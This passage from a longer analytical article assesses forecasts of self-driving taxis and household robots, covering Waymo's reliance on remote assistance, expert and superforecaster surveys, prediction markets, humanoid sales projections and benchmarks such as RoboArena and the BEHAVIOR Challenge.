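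The mistakes also came in batches. A human driver who misreads a closure sign makes one mistake, but every Waymo runs the same software, and several may reach the same sign on the same day. Longer testing doesn't help much if the test route has no closed ramp.

### Does a car with remote helpers count as driverless?

Brooks's 2018 list said that a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with passengers free to choose where they get in and out, would come no earlier than 2032. He concedes that Waymo has offered something that "looks and feels like this" since 2024, but he thinks it doesn't count and puts it in his category for achievements that depend on people behind the scenes. When a Waymo can't resolve a situation, it can request advice from a person in a control centre, who looks through its cameras. Brooks also complains that the cars choose the pick-up point and rarely drop him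 at his door.

Brooks describes watching a self-driving car fail at physical common sense. In November 2025, a delivery truck was stopped outside his house on a steep, narrow San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze by, while Brooks walked toward it to make it back up. A person would have seen that the truck was not about to move and turned round. The car eventually turned round, and Brooks infers that a remote helper had told it to.

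Waymo's defenders can cite the definitions that most companies and regulators use, which come from the engineering body SAE. At SAE's Level 4, a car does all the driving within a limited area or in limited conditions, and nobody has to take over. SAE allows a driverless car to receive remote assistance, in which a person gives advice, and distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a person steers. Brooks replies that Level 4 cars were not supposed to need such help.

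How often the cars need remote help matters more than what people call them. Brooks writes that remote help "is believed to be every few miles of driving" but names no source. The New York Times had reported a similar rate in 2023, once every 2.5 to 5 miles, but for Cruise. Waymo's figures for California are far lower. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, one for every 25 rides, and less than one a day per car. The count may leave out questions that helpers answer while a car keeps moving, so the true rate of contact could be higher, but it would have to be about 50 times higher to match Brooks's figure.

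The answer changes the verdict on some forecasts and not on others:

| Forecast | If remote advice disqualifies a car | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: free choice of stops in a major city, no earlier than 2032 | Not yet wrong | Wrong by about eight years |
| Brooks: 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Almost certainly right | Very probably right |
| Urmson: before late 2019 | Still hasn't happened | About a year late |
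| General Motors: 2019 | Never happened | Three years late |
| Ford: 2021 | Missed | Missed |
| Musk: a million cars in 2020 | Missed | Missed |

On the stricter reading, Brooks was almost entirely right and everyone else was badly wrong. On the looser one, he was much too cautious and Google's engineers were only slightly early. People wanted driverless taxis so they could stop paying a driver for every hour the car is on the road. The looser reading fits that goal better, because answering one question every 200 miles is very little of a driver's job.

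Brooks has a better argument about what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a helper a request for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections until the company paused the service. An average of one request per 200 miles is therefore a poor guide to how many helpers a company needs on its worst day.

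The cars also need work that remote helpers can't do. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car is stuck, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close it. Other people clean the cars and plug them in.

### One ride in five by 2030?

In a 2025 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would take place in Level 4 cars in 2030. The share in late 2024 was 0.27%. The median expert expected 20%, while members of the public expected 12%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected 8%. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* also forecasts roughly 8%, based on a fleet of about 35,000 cars.

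The current share can be estimated from Waymo's ride counts. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, so a 0.27% share implies a national market of around 55 million rides a week. In September 2026 it gave 357,000 a week in California, where it keeps somewhat more than half of its cars. If its cars elsewhere are about as busy, it gives roughly 600,000 rides a week nationally, or 1.1% of a market of the same size. Including Tesla and Zoox would raise the share slightly, while market growth would lower it slightly.

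That is four times the share of late 2024, so it has slightly more than doubled each year. To reach each forecast for 2030, it would have to keep growing at these rates:

| Forecast for 2030 | Share of rides | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 115% |
| Public | 12% | 90% |
| Superforecasters, Goldman Sachs | 8% | 70% |

The experts' figure therefore depends on the growth of the past two years continuing for almost four more. Ride data from California suggest that it may not. September's rides were up 50% on a year earlier, but Hubbard notes that they were only 8% above April's peak. Growth of 50% a year would bring the national share to about 5% in 2030. California is one of Waymo's oldest markets, though, and newer cities should grow faster for a while.

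Demand is another worry. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven with no passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before, because the company's total driving grew faster than its rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that cars were preparing to serve new areas.

The experts' forecast for 2027 looks worse. Their median was 7.3%, which would require the share to grow more than sixfold in about a year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the survey work, explained his much lower numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started from the 0.27% and assumed it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The same assumption gives 1.08% for 2026, almost exactly where the share seems to be.

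Mayland thought the other experts had raised their estimates of how fast self-driving cars would spread because AI was progressing fast. He expected regulators and the slow process of opening city by city to limit that spread, and warned that a single year without growth would change his forecast dramatically. The freeway ban could cause such a year. Rides in California averaged about 9% lower in July and August than in June, while the first freeway pause was in force or just ending, then recovered strongly in September.

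The share in 2030 will more likely fall between 5% and 15% than reach 20%.

### What carries over to other robots

Rare events will matter for household robots as they did for cars. The ride in Austin in 2015 showed that a car could handle a normal trip, and developers spent most of the next five years on unusual ones. A robot that clears 50 tables in a demonstration has probably not had to deal with a candle left burning. Household robots will also share their software, so if one puts a certain brand of glass pan on a hot stove, the others will make the same mistake in every home with that pan.

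As Levine argues, most household errors do less harm than a crash, so companies should be able to start selling robots that are much less reliable than self-driving cars. Goldberg's package-sorting machines need a person's help a few times an hour and still do paid work, because an employee can pick up the parcel. A taxi that needed help as often would strand several passengers a day. Useful robots for factories and warehouses will therefore probably take less than the 15 years that passed between the desert race and the first public self-driving taxi service. The comparison fits better for robots that lift elderly people or cook, where a single mistake can injure someone.

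The regulatory history of self-driving cars applies only partly to other robots. California passed its first law on self-driving cars in 2012, allowed testing without a driver in 2018, and adopted rules for commercial passenger services in 2020 and 2021, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. No company needs a similar set of permits to sell a machine that folds towels. But the rules probably didn't cause most of the delay to cars, since Arizona had far fewer and Waymo still didn't open there until 2020. The greater danger for household robots is a ban after an accident, which could come quickly if one badly hurt a child.

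Waymo expanded one area at a time, mapping each in detail first. Warehouse robots can spread in much the same way, one building at a time. Homes are less suited to this approach because each map would serve only one household, far fewer people than use a street map, and would go out of date when the household rearranged things.

Driving is also a much narrower job. Brooks points out that a car has three controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid has around 80 joints. Every taxi trip is the same task, getting from one place to another without touching anything, so each mile of practice helps with the next. A housekeeping robot has to touch nearly everything, and practice at making beds will teach it little about scrubbing a pan.

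## How surveys, forecasting platforms and market forecasts have done

The forecast that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 was the median answer from a panel of experts. Combining forecasts usually helps, because one person's wild guess barely moves the median, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as assuming that robots will improve as quickly as chatbots.

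Group forecasts are easier to score than most of Musk's or Brooks's because the organisers write down the question and collect numerical answers. Several group forecasts about robots have now reached their deadlines, but those about household robots are still open.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For each task, they combined the answers into one probability curve and reported when it reached 50%. Only three of the tasks need a robot, and the table compares these with five that need only software. Most of the software outcomes come from the writer Scott Alexander, who scored the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023.

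| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Not by then, and probably not yet |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | Late 2024 | Not by then |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | Very probably possible since April 2026 |
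| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | Early 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | 2050 | Probably by 2025 |

The laundry question requires a robot to match a person in both quality and speed. Even Weave's laundromat robots still need remote help with some folds, so the 5.6-year forecast was at least four years too short.

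The date forecast for a machine to build any LEGO set also passed. In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting when a machine would match a kindergartner at building with LEGO, which should be much easier. Their estimate, listed beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public* (2024), was March 2027.

The running forecast was wrong in the other direction. In April, Honor's humanoid ran a half marathon (Associated Press, 2026) at a pace that would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, over half a minute faster than any person has run that distance. The forecasting question was about a different race, but a robot that can hold this pace for 21 km should be able to hold it for 5 km. The robot navigated the course autonomously, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026),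 and a remotely controlled robot of the same model was two minutes faster. Only six of 20 teams had finished the previous year's race, according to UNB's *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon record in Beijing race* (2026).

How wrong these forecasts look depends partly on how the answers are summarised. Alexander's dates for the same survey differ from the paper's, sometimes by several years. He gives 2026 for the running task and 2023 for the history essay, which would make both forecasts exactly right. By his count, the researchers had dated six tasks too early and six too late as of 2023, so they showed no general bias towards optimism or pessimism.

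### Dates that move with the calendar

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to Alexander, the 2022 group expected robots to fold laundry and build LEGO sets by 2027 and to win the 5 km race by 2032.

Other researchers asked similar questions in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do the laundry task within ten years and the LEGO task within nine. The estimated wait for laundry was 5.6 years in 2016, ten in 2019 and five in 2022, so it shortened by about half a year over six years of progress in robotics. Only 17 to 20 people answered for each task in 2019, so the jump to ten years may be chance.

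The 2019 group also gave a 50% chance that a robot would assemble IKEA furniture within five and a half years, or by about 2025. Epoch AI still graded this task as early research in February 2026.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by judging how hard the task sounds and giving a number of years to match, rather than by working out a date. If a task sounds "hard but not impossible", they might say six years whether they are asked in 2016 or in 2022. He compares this to Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found a similar habit in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that they had collected. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

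This habit does little harm when progress is slow, but it led to large errors about software in 2022. Nine of the tasks on the list happened earlier than the researchers surveyed that year expected, and none happened later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, in the view of Alexander's judges, achieved five of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also forecast that AI would win at poker in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019.

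*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third survey, from 2023. The AI researchers surveyed gave 33 of 39 tasks, including folding laundry, at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The six they thought would take longer included proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and installing the electrical wiring in a new house, a harder physical job that this survey added. They expected laundry folding to come sooner than wiring, which looks right so far, since robots already fold some laundry commercially, while those on construction sites still mostly do single steps.

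The dates in these surveys are less exact than they look. The researchers called a task "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, should it choose to. If no laboratory tries to build a LEGO robot, nobody can say for certain that the forecast was wrong. The answers also depend heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, people asked for the year by which AI had an even chance of beating humans at every task gave answers about 17 years ahead, while the answers of people asked for the probability by certain fixed years implied 34 years.

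### Scores from a tournament and a website

Surveys of AI researchers measure the opinions of people who know the technology but may have no practice at forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for a tournament, some of them experts in AI, climate or other fields and others superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

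One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Both groups get a very poor Brier score for this:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters and the experts also both underestimated how well language models would do on three written tests. Across the four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

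The superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than there was. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Companies have to build, power and maintain these machines, as they do robots, but the machines' progress also depends on energy prices and subsidies, so they are only loosely comparable to a robot that loads a dishwasher.

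Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This supports Dan Mayland's approach to forecasting driverless rides, which also started from the current trend.

Metaculus, which anybody can join, has a longer record on AI. In an early batch of 41 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date, the forecasters' probabilities implied that about 17 of the events would happen, and 11 did. Their average Brier score was 0.20, a little better than always saying 50%. On 16 other questions that asked for a number, about eight results would have fallen inside the range to which the forecasters gave a 50% chance if they had judged their own uncertainty well. Only two did, and the rest were a mix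 of higher and lower than expected.

Most of the yes-or-no questions in that batch ran for less than three months, so their results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2032. AI also seems harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI, in which the forecasters beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. Their lead was about 30% smaller on the AI questions.

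### Too early on robots, too late on software?

All three scored forecasts about handling objects were too early. Researchers expected robots to fold laundry, build LEGO sets and assemble furniture sooner than they did, though two of these forecasts came from the same survey. Running was the only robot task achieved on time or early, and it doesn't require handling anything. This fits Epoch AI's finding that robots are better at moving around than at using their hands.

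The evidence that forecasters were too late on software is much weaker than it looks. The nine early tasks from the 2022 survey and the four AI questions from the tournament make 13 cases where progress came sooner than forecast. But ChatGPT alone accounts for five of them, and all four tournament questions concern language models or mathematics. The misses mostly reflect one surprise, how quickly general AI models improved after 2022. Before that, forecasters sometimes expected software progress too early, as with Angry Birds and the first batch of Metaculus questions.

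The record is better evidence that people underestimate how hard it is for robots to handle objects than that they will always do so by the same amount. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that forecasts are always too early on robots and too late on software, and to add a fixed number of years to every robot forecast. The three forecasts about handling objects date from before robots ran on general models. If those models now improve robots as Levine expects, forecasters who learned from the laundry question could predict dates that are too late, as researchers did with chatbots in 2022.

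### When forecasters expect a household robot

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by Stone and colleagues, including Rodney Brooks, predicted that new research on robot arms would be "applicable in the home, perhaps around 2025". In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots were making beds in homes where they had not been trained. The date was therefore right if "applicable" means that the research works in a real home, but too early if it means that people can buy the result and rely on it.

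A better-known forecast has the same problem. In a 2023 PLOS ONE study, 65 AI experts from the UK and Japan estimated that machines could do 39% of housework within ten years. Verdict describes this as the share of home chores that robots will be doing by 2033, which also depends on how many homes have robots. If a household spends 20 hours a week on chores, 39% is about eight hours. A robot might be able to take over those eight hours in 2033 even if only one home in a thousand has one.

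Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money, has a much more exact question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* In December 2025, bettors put the chance at 49%. The robot must do at least five of six kinds of chore (cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plants and pets) as well as most people, take no more than five times as long, and need rescuing in no more than 5% of chores.

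These conditions are hard to meet. The robot can skip only one kind of chore, so one that can't cook must do every other kind, including ironing and feeding the pets. To finish 95% of 20-step chores without help, it would have to get each step right, or fix its own mistake, 99.7% of the time.

On the other hand, the Manifold question allows the robot to cost any amount, and it requires good independent reviews from real homes but not large sales. One bettor thought a working robot that cost $1 million to run might well exist soon. Levine's robot housekeeper would have to keep a home going for at least six months on a few instructions, which is more than the Manifold question requires. The bettors gave Manifold's easier robot about the same odds by the end of 2029 as Levine gave his by 2030, so they were probably a little more cautious than he was.

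Metaculus has a question with nearly the same title, and its forecasters were more cautious still. In November 2025, 53 of them expected a reliable and general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. If that range covers the middle half of the probability, as Metaculus ranges normally do, they saw roughly a 30% chance of such a robot before 2030, almost 20 percentage points lower than bettors on Manifold did a month later.

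The dates vary a lot from task to task:

| What the robot must do | Estimate | Forecasters | When they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a personal computer on its own | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| General household work, reliably | August 2032 | 53 | November 2025 |
| Change a baby's nappy safely without help | July 2041 | 18 | November 2025 |

The first row comes from the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. Building a computer requires much more precision than changing a nappy, but a robot that bends a connector can try again with a new part. The 11-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that forecasters think safety around people will take longer than fine movement, though a few enthusiasts could shift the estimates in groups of only 18 and 19 people.

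Metaculus forecasters have become much more optimistic that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. Their estimate rose from 45% in November 2025 to 74% in July 2026, when 112 people had taken part. The newer forecast will score better than the older one if such a robot arrives in time, and worse if it doesn't. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.07 or 0.55, compared with 0.30 or 0.20 for the older forecast.

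Part of the rise may reflect real progress. Forecasters list Physical Intelligence's π0.7, published in April, among the developments affecting the question. They also say that uncertainty about the resolution criteria makes a "yes" more likely. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, and GEN-1.5 can learn a short task from one recorded demonstration. A generous judge might soon accept a cheap robot that learns simple tasks from video and often gets them wrong. The 74% is therefore a poor guide to when a robot could be trusted with the washing-up.

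### The panel whose slowest scenario included household robots

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to replace vague claims about AI with forecasts that people can check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer them, so the institute can compare the groups and track how each group's forecasts change.

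One of the first questions gave the panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, household robots can already make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. They are slower than most people and need consistent surroundings and occasional guidance.

Critics objected that the slowest scenario still assumed a lot of progress. Somebody who thought that no robot would be loading dishwashers in 2030 had no scenario that matched their view, and putting capable robots at the bottom of the scale might lead everyone else to see them as the least to expect. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the "best matching" scenario, so anything slower than the slow scenario would count as slow. That is a fair answer about AI in general, but it means that a vote for slow progress could come from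 somebody who expects household robots by 2030 or from somebody who doesn't. The results therefore can't be used as a forecast about household robots.

The scenario is also less ambitious about robots than the criticism suggests. A robot that loads a dishwasher slowly, in a tidy kitchen and with occasional human help, is not far beyond what laboratories have shown. The scenario is hard to judge, though, because panellists were instructed to count an ability only if the AI was typically about as reliable as a human professional, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that needs guidance.

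The institute did correct a different mistake. It had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the percentage of the panel expected to choose a scenario is not the probability that it will happen. Suppose Maria is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and Tom thinks 30% is only the most likely of many possible results. Both answer 30%, and neither has said how likely slow progress is. After critics pointed this out, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. It left the slow scenario unchanged because the panel had already answered.

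The panel's numerical questions are more useful. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same panel's forecast for driverless rides looks too high. This again fits the pattern of software arriving earlier than forecast and physical machines later, although the question about rides has four years left to run.

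That report also gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but this is not a forecast for robots. The institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so an AI could meet it without being able to handle objects.

### How many robots companies will sell

Sales forecasts get the most press, but they can come true without robots becoming much more useful. In December 2015, Juniper Research predicted that more than one in ten American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25. Siegel (2015), in *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, asked what those robots would look like and what they would do. Robot vacuum cleaners count as consumer robots, so sales of them could make the forecast right even if no household had a robot that could pick up objects from the floor.

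Forecasters now mostly predict numbers of humanoid robots, and their figures differ widely. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's figures from March. *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (AZoRobotics, 2026) reports the research firm Berg Insight's figures from September, and *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (Gunn, 2026) reports JPMorgan's from November.

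| Forecast | Covers | 2026 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | World shipments | 90,000 | 1.2 million | – |
| Berg Insight | World shipments | 16,000 | About 130,000, if growth is steady | 26 million in 2040 |
| JPMorgan | US production | – | 300,000 to 400,000 | 1.5 million by 2035 |

There is nearly enough data to score the forecasts for 2026. Counterpoint estimates that over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months, already more than twice Berg Insight's forecast for the whole year. Berg Insight published that forecast in September, after other firms had counted around 20,000 robots in the first half, so it is probably using a narrower definition of a humanoid. Shipments will reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 only if companies ship about 52,000 robots in the last three months of the year, more than three times as many as in the previous three.

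Berg Insight's arithmetic is also slightly off. The firm says shipments will grow by 63.7% a year from 2026 to 2040, but 14 years at that rate would turn 16,000 into about 16 million, and reaching 26 million would take 15 years. A small change in the growth rate or the number of years changes the result by ten million robots, which is a good reason not to take any figure for 2040 seriously.

JPMorgan's forecast requires the fastest growth. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so companies elsewhere shipped fewer than 700. If American factories made all of those and keep up the pace, they will produce about 1,400 this year. Reaching 300,000 in 2030 would mean nearly quadrupling production every year for four years. A ban on Chinese robots would help American manufacturers find customers but wouldn't make their robots better at the work.

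None of the three forecasts separates robots that do useful work from those that dance, greet visitors or collect data. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) comes closer, because it covers only humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. In October 2025, 23 forecasters put that total at 3.47 million. Bank of America, one of the most optimistic banks, expects shipments for all uses to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If growth is steady, that adds up to about 2.4 million over the five years, which is fewer than the Metaculus forecasters expected for domestic tasks alone.

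## What would show that progress is faster than expected

Companies could ship a million humanoids in 2030 without one of them clearing a table unaided, so shipments are a poor sign that useful robots are close. A useful sign is one that is much likelier to appear if broadly useful robots are near (within five years, say) than if they are far off. The ratio of those two chances is the likelihood ratio, and it sets how far the sign should move a forecast:

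odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if near / chance of the sign if far)

Suppose Maria thinks broadly useful robots have a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If she then sees a sign of progress that is four times as likely if the robots are that close as if they aren't, her odds rise to 1, or a 50% chance. A polished demonstration that is only 1.2 times as likely would raise her original odds to 0.3, or a 23% chance. These numbers are illustrative.

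| Sign | Chance if near | Chance if far | Maria's forecast if it appears | Her forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished demonstration | 90% | 75% | 23% | 9% |
| Strong sign of fast progress | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| Strong sign of slow progress | 10% | 50% | 5% | 31% |

Maria can multiply the ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent. Ten independent demonstrations would raise her estimate from 20% to 61%, but ten real ones should raise it far less, because every company publishes its best work whether or not useful robots are near.

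### Signs that prove little

A robot that succeeds at a task one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and a company can publish the successful take. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selecting the best results can raise a robot's apparent success rate. The system completed 41% of its attempts at household tasks in simulation, but the figure was 79.5% when the researchers took the best result for each test scene from all their past runs.

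Viewers often can't tell whether a robot is working without a human operator, either. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, one was partly labelled, five had no label, and the site couldn't check the tenth. One of the unlabelled videos shows Unitree's H2-X humanoid lifting a car off a trapped person. Figure's uncut hour of package sorting is better evidence because nobody edited out the failures.

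Investment is also a weak sign of faster progress, since investors have funded humanoids without waiting for satisfied customers. Deposits are hardly better, because a buyer risks almost nothing by paying a small, refundable one. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the New York startup Tuesday Labs is taking refundable $200 deposits for Voxel, a home robot that still needs a major hardware redesign and won't reach customers before 2028.

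New hardware is a weak sign of faster progress because it can remove a reason for delay without showing that the robot works. The hands of 1X's household robot, Neo, now have touch sensors and force control, which Brooks considers essential for dexterity. But Vargas notes in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that Neo still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. High scores on question-answering tests are also weak signs, as are shipments to theme parks and laboratories.

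### Signs that would change a forecast

After misjudging humanoid investment, State of AI now tracks whether customers renew, how much they use their robots, how often people must intervene, and what maintenance, safety and installation cost. Those figures are hard to fake for long. The table adds three signs of how well robots perform in new homes, on new tasks and with new bodies. Its thresholds are judgement calls, and readers who prefer different ones should set them before the results arrive.

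| Sign | Measure and threshold | View it would hurt | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests in unseen homes | Robots finish 95% of chores without help in 60 homes, with outsiders choosing both | Homes come later; more than a decade | Had not appeared |
| Falling intervention rates | Published help per hour halves every six months for two years, on the same jobs | More than a decade | Single figures, no published trend |
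| Customers who renew | Customers keep 80% of at least 1,000 robots for a second year, at full price | More than a decade; if the customers are households, also homes come later | Had not appeared |
| New tasks from few examples | 90% success on 20 tasks chosen by outsiders, after ten demonstrations or fewer | More than a decade | Partly: short, simple tasks |
| One model on unfamiliar robots | 90% success on five new robot bodies, within five times a person's time | More than a decade | Partly: slow pick-and-place |

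### Homes that nobody prepared

The Manifold question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* contains much of what a test of home robots would need. Besides the limits on time and rescues, it requires the robot to avoid pets, handle glassware safely, learn a household's routines, respond to gestures as well as words, and cope with "multi-level spaces". The last requirement could exclude a wheeled robot that works very well in a bungalow, and the question's creator has discretion over such cases. A test with a fixed list of homes and chores would leave less room for dispute.

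Brooks's condition is narrower, since his robot only has to move around "just about any US home". He complains that the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. If "just about any" means 95% of homes, a robot that navigated 59 randomly chosen homes without a failure would meet his condition with 95% confidence. A robot that works in only 95% of homes would pass 59 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

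Such a result from a laboratory robot in 2027 wouldn't prove Brooks wrong, but a product on sale before 2030 would. That product might still be unable to pick up a plate, so a forecast about housework must also cover the chores themselves.

The closest existing test on real robots is *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025). Evaluators at seven universities ran more than 600 pairwise comparisons of seven general robot models, without fixed tasks or locations. They didn't know which model was which, so they couldn't favour one. But RoboArena uses a single arm on a table, mostly for picking things up and putting them down. It also ranks models against each other, so if every model became twice as reliable, the ranking might not change.

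An outside test needs protection from the companies competing in it. By mid-2026, RoboArena had no clear winner, and some of its highest-ranked models had been tested in few trials. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams volunteered as evaluators and then often left assigned comparisons unfinished. In June, the maintainers said they had found evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*).

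Testing in homes is also expensive. The same article on leaderboards describes an earlier contest at Meta in which robots had to fetch any named object in a home. About 60 teams entered the simulated round, but the organisers tried only three systems in a real apartment that Meta had built for the purpose.

### The BEHAVIOR challenge

Simulation makes large tests affordable. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated two-armed robot had to complete 100 household tasks in seven scenes. The organisers ran the leading entries on hidden versions of the tasks. Their rules allow one attempt at each version and forbid teams from assembling an entry from their best runs.

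| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, compared with a teleoperator's average | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Winner's success at whole tasks | 12.4% | 48.2% |

The winning team, The North Star, shares its name with a Huawei team that scored 7.6% on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025. Easier new tasks can't explain the improvement. On the public versions of the original 50 tasks, this year's second-place system, by He and colleagues, completed 38% of its attempts, compared with 11% for the 2025 winner.

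That is very fast progress on long tasks under rules that outsiders set. But teams had 200 demonstrations of every task, so the contest didn't test whether robots can do unfamiliar chores, and simulated plates are easier to handle than real, wet ones. If the result is twice as likely in the near case as otherwise, it would raise Maria's probability of that case from 20% to 33%.

### New tasks and unfamiliar robots

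Epoch AI's task definitions contain useful thresholds for transfer. A robot must assemble a piece of IKEA furniture it never trained on, within four times the time an average person needs. It must insert keys it has not seen before. After it connects the cables inside a PC, the computer must start and run normally, which leaves little doubt about whether the robot succeeded. The same check would suit Metaculus's question about robots that build a whole PC.

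GEN-1.5's results from a single demonstration are only a partial sign, because Generalist AI chose the tasks. General AI models can also learn from demonstrations without retraining. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra studied the recordings that came with several simulated tests and wrote itself notes and code. It then reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, where the leading model on the main leaderboard averages 36%. However, it needed up to ten times the normal number of steps and did worst on tasks that had no demonstrations of their own.

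The same team tried Astra on eight real robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid, without training it for any of them:

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way and searching, on a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

This is the best evidence so far that one model can control unfamiliar robots, and it counts against the claim that every new robot body needs its own large dataset. With one pair of robot hands, however, Astra failed at all three grasps until a person wrote grasping instructions for it, and then succeeded at all three. An operator held an emergency stop throughout. The samples are also small, so 17 successes in 18 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

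*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger test that anyone can repeat, with 1,156 tasks on 47 simulated robots. Astra came first, completing 34% of the 456 hardest tasks with only the robot's sensors and usually no restarts. On the 391 tasks also run with unlimited restarts and full information from the simulator, it completed 77% with those advantages and 30% without them. Restarts helped more than exact information about where everything was. Although a household robot can retry a failed grasp, it can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

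### Help and renewals

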